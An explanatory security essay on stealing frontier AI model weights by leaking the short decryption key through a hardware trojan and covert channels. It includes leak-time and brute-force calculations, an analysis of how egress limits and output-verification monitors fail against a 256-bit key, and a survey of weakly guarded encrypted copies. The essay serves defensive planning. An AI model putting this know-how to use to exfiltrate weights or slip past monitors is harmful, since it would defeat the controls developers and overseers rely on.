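# Stealing the key instead of the weights: hardware trojans and encrypted AI models

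## Encrypted weights, keys and hardware trojans

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Developers therefore try to keep the weights encrypted, so that they have to protect a very short key instead of a very large file. The key shortcut is a way of stealing a model that exploits this. The thief gets the encrypted weights by ordinary means, such as breaking into a storage account, and gets the key from a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during design, manufacture or packaging. The trojan sends the key out over a hidden channel, a way of getting information out of a chip that the chip's owner does not know about. Because the key is so short, even an extremely slow channel is enough.

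### Weights and their size

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the fixed numbers in those calculations. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because they are the end product of costly data, algorithms and computing. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. He still needs the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and computers to run it on. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and he may be able to work it out from them. He can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

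The size of the file is the number of weights times the space each one takes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Companies that keep their models closed rarely publish the number, so the best current comparison is a model that anyone may download. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, one of the strongest of these in late 2026, lists 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight, they take up 5.6 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), and at 4 bits, a common compressed format, 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the published size of the earlier Kimi K3, which also has 2.8 trillion weights, as 1.56 terabytes. One to several terabytes is a reasonable guess for a closed frontier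 model too.

### Encryption, and the key to the key

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to lock and to unlock. A standard choice for bulk data is AES-256-GCM, where AES is the cipher, 256 is the length of the key in bits, and GCM is the procedure for applying the cipher to long data. AES on its own scrambles one block of 16 bytes. In GCM the computer feeds it a counter that goes up by one for each block, and every scrambled counter value yields 16 bytes that look random. The computer then combines these with 16 bytes of the file by exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree:

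C = P ⊕ E(K, counter)

Here P is a block of the original, K the key, E the cipher and C the encrypted block. Repeating the operation on C with the same key and counter restores P. Each byte of the original becomes one encrypted byte, so encryption adds only a starting value for the counter, usually 12 bytes, and a 16-byte tag used to detect tampering. One starting value covers at most about 69 gigabytes, so a 1.56-terabyte model file must be split into at least 23 pieces, each with its own starting value and tag. Together these can add as little as 644 bytes.

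Encryption concentrates the secret in a 256-bit (32-byte) key, though it doesn't make the weights any easier to carry off. The cipher is public and the starting value is sent unencrypted, so the thief lacks only the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many to guess. Unless someone finds a mathematical break of the cipher, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the risks, the model's secrecy depends entirely on the key.

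The at-rest key encrypts the stored weights. A careful operator encrypts this key under another key, the wrapping key, instead of leaving it in readable form next to the file, and can then store the wrapped result anywhere. The wrapping key stays in a key-management service, a server that performs operations with keys on request without giving them out, or in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built for the same purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that decrypting the model then depends on having permission under the service's policy instead of on knowing a key. They add that an intruder who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account can edit the policy and have the service decrypt the weights.

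The more important limit of wrapping here is that some device must hold the unwrapped at-rest key, at least briefly. The weights have to be unencrypted wherever the model runs, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. A thief who gets the unwrapped key from that device doesn't need the wrapping key.

### Where the key goes

The preferred place for that device is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware shuts out even the operating system and turns off the debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run. The weights enter the TEE encrypted and are decrypted inside it. Intel's TDX provides a TEE for a whole virtual machine on the main processor, and Nvidia's H100, an accelerator chip that does the heavy arithmetic, has its own. Confidential computing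 means running work inside TEEs that can prove what they are.

The proof is attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual form. The chip takes short digital fingerprints, called measurements, of the firmware, the operating system and the application code. It signs them with a key that is rooted in the hardware and that the manufacturer vouches for. This signing key depends on an identity key, a private key fixed in the chip when it was made. A remote user can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the expected ones.

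A key-release service hands over the at-rest key only after checking an attestation. Bartock and colleagues describe a prototype that ran a small diabetes-prediction model on a rented cloud machine. The program in the TEE first generates a public key for encryption and a private key for decryption, then sends the public key with its attestation. The service checks the attestation against its policy, fetches the model's key from the key-management system (which applies its own policy), and returns it encrypted so that only the program's private key can decrypt it. The program then decrypts the model's key and uses it to decrypt the model. Bartock and colleagues write that the model's key never appears in readable form outside the TEE "under normal operation", provided the machine has its security patches and has passed attestation.

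That arrangement protects well against a dishonest cloud company or a hacker who controls the operating system. But it also delivers the at-rest key, in readable form, to the inside of a particular chip, so the protection depends entirely on that chip.

### Hardware trojans

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on AI chips, describes hardware trojans as circuits that do harm without the original designer's knowledge. A trojan typically has a trigger, the condition that sets it off, and a payload, what it then does. The payload may corrupt results, drain a battery, or leak information. An attacker who wants to steal the key needs a payload that leaks information. The trigger helps hide the trojan. Manufacturers test finished chips by running them and checking the results, and a trojan that acts only in rare circumstances will probably stay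 inactive during the tests.

Attestation is unlikely to catch a hardware trojan either, because it checks only software fingerprints. A chip with a few extra gates can load the right firmware, measure it correctly and sign the result with its genuine identity key. The key-release service would accept the signed result and send the at-rest key.

Many people have a chance to put a trojan in a chip before it reaches its buyer. Lee and colleagues single out the suppliers of ready-made design blocks, which chip designers buy and build around, and the outside foundries that manufacture the chips. An engineer at the design company or someone at the firm that packages the finished silicon could also do it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that an attacker could tamper with hardware or swap it on the way to the data center.

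Making a trojan that works and stays hidden takes much more than access, so the natural suspect is a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by an industry task force, plans for an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. It warns that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms".

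A trojan in the right part of an accelerator could read the decrypted weights directly, without needing the key. But it would still have to get them out, and a hidden channel slow enough to escape notice will not carry terabytes.

### The argument

The key shortcut gets around this. Stated in full, it has four premises:

1. The attacker can obtain an encrypted copy of the weights.
2. The key that opens that copy passes through a compromised chip.
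3. The trojan can get a few hundred bits from the chip to a receiver.
4. The key is still useful when it arrives.

If all four conditions hold, an attacker can steal the model through a channel far too slow to carry the weights. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes to send, while a 1.56-terabyte weight file takes almost 400,000 years.

The logic is hard to fault, so any disagreement has to be about the four premises. Defenders have an easier task than it may look, since they only need to make one premise false. But it would be a mistake to estimate a probability for each premise and multiply them as if they were unrelated, because an organization that can plant a circuit in someone else's chip is probably also good at stealing files.

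Obtaining an encrypted copy of the weights looks like the easiest part of the theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their threat model that the attacker may completely control the storage holding the encrypted weights, and they accept that this storage can be less secure than the TEE. That is sensible if the encryption is good. But they warn about "harvest now, decrypt later", where a thief keeps the encrypted file until he can decrypt it, perhaps with a quantum computer or by later breaking into the key-management service. A trojan that leaks the key would also let him decrypt it, and he could have arranged the trojan before he took the file.

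A key stolen through a compromised chip is useful only if it decrypts the copy of the weights that the thief has. Many keys pass through a chip, and most of them can't do this. A session key, for example, temporarily protects data on one link, such as the one between the main processor and the accelerator. It decrypts whatever the thief recorded on that link, but not a file in cloud storage. The stored file is encrypted with an at-rest key, which an H100 may or may not ever hold, because in some designs the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator.

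For the channel to work, the chip must leak the key and someone must pick up the signal. Sending the key takes at least 256 bits, and more with any allowance for errors. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive machines in shielded racks on a network with no outside connection, which would make the signal difficult to receive.

A stolen key can still be useful after the owner changes it. Encrypting the weights again under a new key protects the new copy, but a copy the thief already has still opens with the old key. The thief needs a file and a key that match, and he can acquire them in either order.

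### Why planners who rely on size should care

Much current thinking about protecting weights treats their size as an asset. RAND lists it among its technical assumptions: frontier models take up terabytes and will grow, so theft is easier to monitor or prevent. RAND also supplied the scale on which the field now measures defenses, with five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that differ by the attacker they should stop:

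- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets
- SL3: criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority

A trojan in an AI accelerator is a threat mainly at the top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, where defenses that rely on the size of the weights are also strictest. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

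The main defense that relies on the size of the weights is the egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a network in a given time. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output at SL4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025), which announced the security measures for Claude Opus 4, included early controls of this kind and explained that they use the size of the weights to create a security advantage. Thiergart and colleagues go furthest. They want hardware to enforce the cap so that the weights stay in even if every alarm fails. They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

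*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, reasons that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. This remains true when an attacker steals a key instead of the weights, but 10 gigabytes can hold more than 300 million AES-256 keys. Compression would let defenders set the cap much lower without hurting users, as the paper proposes, but any cap that lets a model answer in ordinary sentences also lets a 32-byte key through. A hidden channel may also bypass the metered network.

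RAND's interviewees disagreed about these caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and little hindrance to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it. Key theft raises a different problem, because a cap only counts data that crosses one boundary. If an encrypted copy of the weights sits in cloud storage outside that boundary, a thief who can get the key can take the copy from there without the cap registering it. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues creates a similar opening by design, since it requires transfers too large for the cap to leave on encrypted physical media. It also requires each accelerator to keep the keys for its encrypted data paths in a secure element, a protected key store on the device. This protects the keys well from the host computer, but not from anyone who tampered with the accelerator at the factory.

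The draft relies on careful purchasing and checking of hardware to address that danger. Buyers would test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work, and would inspect critical components with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. A rarely triggered trojan can pass the functional tests. Physical inspection is more promising, though a small change in a modern chip is hard to find.

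A model's size still protects it only if every copy of the weights, encrypted or not, stays behind the egress limit. A thief who steals the key then has nothing to decrypt. But this requires the owner to guard the encrypted copies about as closely as the readable ones, and avoiding that is much of the reason for encrypting them.

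## How many bits have to leave: the key compared with the weights

The leak time, which is how long a secret takes to get out through a hidden channel, puts a number on the difference between stealing a key and stealing the weights:

leak time = bits to send ÷ channel rate

One terabyte is a convenient round size for the weights of a large model, and it comes to 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Channel rate | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights |
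|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | about 250,000 years |
| 1 kilobit per second | 0.26 seconds | about 250 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 0.26 milliseconds | about 93 days |

At any given rate, sending the weights takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ times as long as sending the key. To leak the weights within a year, a trojan would have to send about 250 kilobits per second continuously, while leaking the key in the same time would require only one bit every 34 hours. A defender might notice the faster channel but would have very little to detect in the slower one.

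Security researchers worried about short secrets long before anyone worried about model weights. Jonathan Millen's 1999 paper *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* looked back at the official guidance on covert, or hidden, channels. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, had treated 100 bits per second as a high rate of leakage because many terminals ran at about that speed. Official guidance found channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. Millen pointed out that the most valuable information on a system is probably a 512-bit encryption key, and asked how long it would stay secret at one bit per second, which works out to eight and a half minutes.

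Five years earlier, Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, had explained why the usual way of rating a channel misses this. Engineers rate a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages reliably in the long run. For a channel without noise,

C = lim (log₂|Sₙ| ÷ n) as n → ∞

where |Sₙ| is the number of different messages the channel can carry in time n. Because this is a limit, it describes very long messages. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in the first tick of the clock and nothing but noise ever after. Its capacity is zero, but the 100 bits have already gone. They therefore propose a "small message criterion" to go with capacity. It would lay down how long a message the owner can tolerate losing, how accurately, and in how much time. An owner might tolerate a hidden channel that needs centuries to carry the weights,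 but the same channel may carry the key in under a second.

### A trojan that leaks weights

A trojan can send out the weights themselves if the model is small. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) built a trojan that hides weights in ordinary Wi-Fi traffic. Its target is an edge device, such as a camera, that runs a small model itself and has a radio. They assume that the device's designer or the chip's foundry adds the trojan, possibly because someone else pays them to.

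The trojan links the memory that holds the weights to the radio transmitter. Wi-Fi sends data in short bursts called frames, and each frame opens with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The trojan alters this pattern slightly to hide one byte in each frame. A normal receiver discards the pattern after locking on, but an eavesdropper with a modified receiver can read the byte within about 30 to 50 meters indoors. The trojan added about 1% to the transmitter's logic, and the ordinary receiver made no more errors than before.

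Barbaza and colleagues give the number of frames needed as

N_f = (N_w × p) ÷ (8 × B)

where N_w is the number of weights, p the bits per weight and B the hidden bytes per frame, here 1. Sending a full-sized frame and waiting for its acknowledgment takes about 322 microseconds, so the channel carries about 3,105 bytes per second. Their largest model, the image classifier MobileNetV3-Large, has 22 megabytes of weights and takes an hour and 58 minutes. YOLO11n, which finds objects in pictures, takes 56 minutes, and a compressed version of the digit recognizer LeNet5 takes 20 seconds.

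The experiment is stronger evidence about the radio link than about the chip. The programmable board that stood in for the victim chip was too small to hold an AI accelerator, so Barbaza and colleagues left the accelerator out and supplied the weights from outside. They argue that a designer or foundry could easily connect the memory to the radio. That is plausible when both are on one chip, but they didn't build that connection.

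By the same formula, a 256-bit key needs 32 frames, which take about a hundredth of a second. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each, would need 1.4 trillion frames and a little over 14 years of uninterrupted transmission. Accelerators in data centers don't normally have a Wi-Fi radio, so these times don't apply to them, but any hidden channel that carries one byte per message would still need the same number of messages. Barbaza and colleagues note that earlier hidden channels of this kind generally leaked keys, which is unsurprising given the difference in size.

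Short messages are also harder to detect. The trojan in the experiment transmits the weights in an endless loop, and every frame gives a monitor another chance to detect it. A trojan that leaked only a key could stop transmitting after 32 frames. Barbaza and colleagues report that a neural network trained on recordings of radio signals can detect this type of channel, though they expect the network to be unreliable against a new design.

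### Flipped bits

Hidden channels are often noisy, so some bits arrive flipped, and the fraction that do is called the bit error rate. With a strong signal, Barbaza and colleagues measured a rate below 10⁻⁸, and the stolen models worked as well as the originals after a single transmission. With a weak signal, at about the minimum for reliable high-speed Wi-Fi, the rate rose to about 7 × 10⁻⁴, and every model except the compressed LeNet5 lost much of its accuracy.

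They reduce the errors by having the trojan send the weights several times, and the eavesdropper takes the most common value for each bit. Three copies brought the error rate below 10⁻⁵, and nine brought it below 10⁻⁸, which was low enough for every model they tried. But sending nine copies also takes nine times as long, almost 18 hours for MobileNetV3-Large.

A language model can often tolerate flipped bits, but not always, and its tolerance depends a great deal on how the computer stores its weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a test on OPT-125M, a small language model with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. The experimenters flipped bits at random at a rate of 3 in 10,000 and repeated this 500 times. Most of the damaged models stayed close to normal, but 26 failed catastrophically.

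Floating-point formats are more fragile. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports tests on three models, including the language model Llama-3.1-8B, in the 16-bit format BF16. Once the error rate reached 10⁻⁷, most runs had near-zero accuracy. The tests also flipped bits in the intermediate results of the calculation, which would not happen in a thief's copy. The fragility comes from the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. In BF16, flipping the exponent's top bit multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸, and a single number that large can swamp everything the model computes. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes the weight by at most half its range.

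Larger models seem to withstand a given number of bit flips better, but this partly reflects that the flips are a smaller share of their bits. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True* (2025), a model with 70 billion weights kept an accuracy of 0.584 after 5,000 flips, while one with 1.5 billion fell to 0.048. A noisy channel flips a fixed share of the bits it carries, so a larger model would arrive with more flipped bits. At an error rate of 10⁻⁷, a terabyte of weights would arrive with 800,000. Models of any size fail if the error rate is high enough. *SANAI* (2026) reports that unprotected language models did no better than chance at every error rate it tested from 1% up.

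A thief could repair some of this damage. A weight of 10³⁶ among values smaller than one is easy to find and replace, and further training might restore part of the lost accuracy. It seems that stolen weights can contain some errors and still be useful, but a thief with a noisy channel would have to send them several times.

A key can't contain any. AES is built so that changing one bit of the key changes the output completely, and a key with one wrong bit turns the encrypted weights into noise. But a nearly right key is still worth a lot, because the thief can search for the right one. He changes a few bits, decrypts the beginning of the file and checks whether the result looks like a model. If k of the 256 bits are wrong and he doesn't know which, the number of keys to try is

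256! ÷ (k! × (256 − k)!)

which for four errors comes to about 1.7 × 10⁸. If some bits never arrived and he knows which ones, each missing bit doubles the number of keys. The times below assume a billion tries per second.

| What the thief received | Keys to try | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bits, 4 of them wrong | 1.7 × 10⁸ | under a second |
| 256 bits, 8 of them wrong | 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 5 days |
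| 256 bits, 16 of them wrong | 10²⁵ | about 300 million years |
| 200 correct bits, 56 missing | 2⁵⁶, or 7 × 10¹⁶ | a little over 2 years |
| 128 correct bits, 128 missing | 2¹²⁸, or 3 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

A thief with a thousand times the computing power would try all 2⁵⁶ keys in 20 hours. DES, the old American encryption standard, also has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, and a purpose-built machine broke a DES key in under three days in 1998. So 200 correct bits are almost as good as the whole key, while 128 are useless. Four missing bits leave only 16 keys to try. Wrong bits take more work than missing ones because the thief has to find them first.

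A noisy channel ruins the weights before it ruins the key, even though a single error does far more harm to the key. If a trojan sends a key once over the weak Wi-Fi link, which has an error rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴, the key has about an 84% chance of arriving without errors and only about a one-in-a-million chance of arriving with more than four. MobileNetV3-Large, sent over the same link, arrives with about 120,000 flipped bits. Even at an error rate of 1%, where the language models in *SANAI* did no better than chance, a key sent once has four errors or fewer about 88% of the time. The trojan can also easily repeat the key, since nine copies take only 288 frames.

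The calculation assumes that errors occur at random and that the thief has at least part of the encrypted file. Without any of the file, he can't tell which of the 170 million keys is right.

### What an egress limit does to a key

An egress limit slows theft, which is a good defense when the thing being stolen is large. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes theft that finishes before anyone can react, theft that takes days or weeks and gives the security team time to step in, and theft that takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing. According to the paper, the defender's two main advantages are that the weights are large and that a model's normal output is fairly predictable.

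Their own defense uses that predictability. They consider an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides the weights inside its answers to users. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the requests and flags answers that the model was unlikely to have produced. For one model they tested, this left the attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

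For the weights, that is a real gain. But half a percent of the traffic is still far more than a key needs. The mathematics of the defense runs into the same difficulty. Rinberg and colleagues prove that an attacker who tries to pass n secret bits in one unflagged answer succeeds with a probability of at most about

2^(ℓτ) ÷ 2ⁿ

where ℓ is the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that models write in) and τ is the number of bits of unexplained variation the filter lets through per token. When n is in the trillions, this is zero for all practical purposes. When n is 256, the formula guarantees nothing once ℓτ reaches 256. If the filter let through one bit per token, an answer of 256 tokens would be long enough.

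A hardware trojan might not need the model's answers to leak the key. Rinberg and colleagues assume that everything leaving the server passes through a monitored gateway, and they explicitly exclude side channels such as timing and power use. That is reasonable for the attack they study, but a trojan might use these side channels.

Tightening the limit makes little difference to this. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes about the strictest arrangement anyone has proposed for a model that still has to be useful. The most capable model sends out only yes-or-no answers, which a weaker model outside uses to improve its own reply. With ten answers per problem, the weaker model solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that only the stronger model could solve before, depending on the benchmark. Someone who controlled those answers would need 26 problems to send out a key and 800 billion to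 send out a terabyte of weights.

A shorter message is also less likely to be caught. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate how long it would take to smuggle out a model the size they assume for GPT-4 (1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each) in text answers to 200,000 fake accounts. They assume that a tenth of the text's bits can carry hidden data and that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day. The theft would then take about 6,000 days, and the thief would have roughly one chance in 400 of finishing unnoticed. A key would fit into just over fifty words sent to one account. The estimate is crude, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, because it keeps the daily chance of detection the same however active the thief is. A better estimate would probably favor the key even more.

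### The encrypted copy still has to leave

The key shortcut moves the terabytes to an ordinary channel but doesn't get rid of them. With M for the size of the weights and K for the size of the key, both in bits, and R for the rate of each channel, the two thefts take

direct theft: M ÷ R_hidden

key shortcut: the longer of M ÷ R_ordinary and K ÷ R_hidden

The shortcut takes only the longer of the two times because both transfers can run at once.

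Suppose the thief can download a one-terabyte file at 100 megabits per second while the trojan sends the key at one bit per second. The file takes 22 hours and the key four minutes. If the defender makes the hidden channel a hundred times slower, the key takes seven hours, but the theft still takes 22 because the two transfers run at the same time. Halving the download speed adds almost a full day. Unless the defender can shut the hidden channel completely or nearly completely, slowing the file is more useful than slowing the key.

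Egress limits are still useful here. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte takes 100 days to leave, whether it is readable or encrypted. A thief who gets the key on the first day still has to wait for the file, and the defender has that time to notice the traffic. But R_ordinary in the formula is the speed of the fastest route to any copy, so the limit causes this delay only if no copy sits outside it.

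Thiergart and colleagues want owners to set the limit based on the model's size, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. They also suggest ways of sending out less data, which would allow a lower limit. For example, a model's private reasoning could stay inside, with only the final answer leaving. These measures would slow the theft of an encrypted copy as much as a readable one, if the copy has to cross the same boundary.

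An attacker could also compress the weights to reduce the amount of data that has to leave. Brown and colleagues shrank a small language model about 16-fold, then restored it with further training, and it lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test. They think 100-fold compression may be possible for larger models. At one bit per second, that would still only cut the time needed to send the weights from 250,000 years to 2,500, so compression can't replace stealing the key when the hidden channel is very slow.

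A thief who relies on a stolen key has to take the encrypted weights at full size, because properly encrypted data looks random and random data doesn't compress. But someone who has broken into the server and can read the weights can compress them before sending them. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, sending out a terabyte of weights takes about six days if they are compressed 16-fold and 100 days if they are encrypted. Compression is therefore a bigger threat than a stolen key to an owner who keeps every copy behind the limit.

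## Getting hold of the encrypted weights

Keeping every copy of a model behind an egress limit is hard, because training and running a large model produces many copies and a thief needs only one. RAND describes 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. One is to find another, less secure copy, which can be enough even if the owner's security is otherwise comprehensive. A thief who expects to get the key has more copies to choose from, because he can also use encrypted ones.

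### Where the copies are

The main copies of the weights usually sit in object storage, which keeps each file as one unit with its own identifier and supports only two basic operations, storing and fetching. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) call it the backbone of storage in AI data centers in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft. It is cheap, can supply data to many machines at once, and is durable, typically because it keeps replicas on other disks or at other sites. Faster storage near the accelerators holds further copies of models in use.

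Storage administrators can access these files, as can any program with permission to read them and any intruder who steals that program's credentials. The access controls are usually good, but people misconfigure them. In a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches cited by RAND, over 11% involved an organization accidentally disclosing its own data. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equivalent to 24 copies of Kimi K3, through an access token that granted more access than intended. At Capital One in 2019, a misconfigured firewall let an intruder reach customers' bank account information.

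Backups and leftover copies are often less well guarded than the main copy. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in a large AI data center fails daily, sometimes hourly, so training jobs save their progress often. Each saved version, or checkpoint, contains a full set of weights, and the late ones are nearly as good as the finished model. RAND warns that old checkpoints and researchers' "temporary" copies can survive without the security team knowing about them. Attackers stole Uber's user data from database backups that the company kept in a less secure environment outside its live service.

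Some copies leave on physical drives. Companies have repeatedly thrown out hard drives without destroying the data, and anyone who handles the waste can take one. Thieves also steal working machines. RAND mentions a Chicago data center that burglars entered four times in two years, the last time overpowering the guard and taking servers. A large storage system spreads each file over many drives, so one stolen drive may hold only fragments of a model, though a backup disk can hold the whole model.

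Weights also travel between sites. A single data center may lack the power and cooling for the largest training runs, so companies split the work. Microsoft, for example, links distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic on such links, and RAND lists capturing weights in transit as a type of wiretapping attack. An eavesdropper needs access to the cable or the equipment along it, which is realistic mainly for a state. The recorded data may also need a different decryption key from the stored file.

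A developer that rents computers from a cloud company, or sells its model through one, stores copies of the encrypted weights on disks the cloud company runs. The cloud company's staff can reach those disks, and its contractors may be able to as well. Hackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to take tens of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. Other customers may also share the machines that hold the weights. RAND recommends that, at SL3 and above, developers keep weights off machines shared with other organizations.

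Some developers may even give the encrypted file to the customer. NVIDIA has published a design for running closed models on a customer's premises, in which the model arrives fully encrypted and the key is sent only after attestation. Because the customer owns the disks and controls the network, he has the encrypted copy without stealing anything. A spy who breaks into the customer's network can also take a copy, and the developer may never find out.

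The number of copies matters as well as how well each is guarded. If a thief has a probability p of getting any one copy within a year, and there are n copies, his chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten copies and a 2% chance of theft for each per year, an attacker has an 18% chance of getting at least one in a year and a 45% chance over three years. The 2% is only an illustration, and the formula treats the copies as independent. One stolen password may open several copies, which would make the chance of getting at least one somewhat lower. Still, deleting unneeded copies is probably one of the cheapest defenses available.

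### Looser rules for encrypted files

Security rules are often more lenient with encrypted data. At SL2, RAND forbids sending weights over public channels unless they are encrypted. Many American laws on reporting data breaches exempt encrypted data as long as the thief didn't get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept storing encrypted weights somewhere less secure than the TEE.

This is sensible as long as the key stays secret, because guarding every encrypted backup like the original would cost a lot and add very little security.

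But an owner who guards the file less carefully because it is encrypted is relying entirely on the key. RAND calls for independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't lose the weights: two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Encryption and access control can count as two layers, but loosening access control leaves the owner with little more than encryption. A trojan that leaks the key then removes that layer from every copy encrypted under the same key, including any that a thief already has.

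RAND's rules partly avoid this problem by limiting all copies, encrypted or not. At SL2, the owner either prevents copies that break the storage rules or regularly searches the network for them. At SL3, only a few central locations hold the weights, no more than 20 people can make a full copy, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The main purpose of these rules is to stop insiders and hackers from taking readable weights, but they also hinder an attacker who plans to steal the key and needs a copy of the encrypted weights.

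### Enclaves, cables and couriers

The SL5 draft is much stricter about encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues would put every system that needs direct access to the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated section of a network that itself has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run there. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, though the draft doesn't yet give a figure.

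When traffic from an enclave leaves the secured area, it must run through physically protected lines, with hardened conduit and alarms, even if it is encrypted. The ordinary rules for the US government's secure rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic. Links between facilities also need at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a trojan in one would leave the other's encryption intact. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with these precautions.

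Anything too big for the limit has to leave an enclave on encrypted physical media, such as couriered disks. This would be a serious burden for companies that train one model at several sites. The draft says such training may become infeasible and speculatively suggests exchanging updates by courier once a day instead.

The disks are the weakest part of the arrangement. Each one can hold a complete encrypted copy of the weights outside the limit, and the draft specifies only "appropriate physical safeguards" for the journey. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a 1.56-terabyte file in 26 minutes and put the disk back. The draft requires two authorized people to be present at all times inside the secured area, and extending that rule to the courier's van would be an obvious improvement.

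Following the draft would make the first premise very hard to satisfy, but it would also prevent a developer from sending the same model to an ordinary customer's server room, because every facility on the network has to meet the full requirements. Whether a thief can get an encrypted copy therefore depends partly on how the developer wants to sell the model.

### Would the thief need a trojan?

The main objection to the key shortcut is that an attacker who can take the encrypted file could probably also take the key or the readable weights using software alone. The trojan would then add years of work for no benefit. The history of real break-ins supports this objection.

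The closest precedent is the theft from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. According to RAND, the attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer more than two years after a fix became available. The attacker recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material, including the keys to LastPass's cloud backups. With that one password, the attacker could get both the backup files and the keys to open them.

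The 38 terabytes of data that Microsoft exposed included backups of employees' computers, which contained keys and passwords. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders used a cryptographic key they had obtained to forge login tokens and enter the accounts of dozens of organizations. Experts told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets a few people in operations or legal departments reach all the encryption keys in an emergency. Some of these people know little about technology, and deceiving one of them is far easier than altering a chip.

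Like a hardware trojan, malicious software that finds the at-rest key in a server's memory needs to send out only 32 bytes. The difference in size between keys and weights is therefore a reason to worry about key theft in general. A trojan matters only when the thief can reach the encrypted file but has no easier way to get the key or the readable weights.

| How the thief gets the encrypted copy | Does the same access give him the key? |
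|---|---|
| Takes over an administrator account that controls both storage and keys | Yes |
| Finds a researcher's copy with the key stored beside it | Yes |
| Steals credentials for storage, or finds it misconfigured | Only if the access extends to the key-management service |
| Taps a link between sites | No |
| Picks up a discarded drive, or copies a courier's disk | No, unless the key is on it too |
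| Receives the model on his own premises under confidential computing | Not through software, if the TEE and attestation work |

In the last three cases the thief has the file but no software route to the key. The clearest example is the customer's premises. Attestation is meant to stop the customer from running software that could read the key, but a trojan in the accelerator can pass attestation. The customer could also place a receiver next to the machine. He might instead attack the machine physically, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A trojan would still have the advantage of working without anyone opening the machine.

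Security researchers already worry about attacks that take the key without going through the owner's software. RAND discusses side channels, which are signals such as power use or radio emissions that a device gives off unintentionally. Many experts think the weights are too large to leak this way, but RAND notes that an attacker could use a side channel to obtain a key that decrypts them. This is almost the same as the key shortcut, except that the key leaks through unintentional signals instead of a trojan. IAPS, a think tank, lists both side channels and tampering with hardware before installation among the neglected threats in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study that drew on 21 experts. IAPS also judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks.

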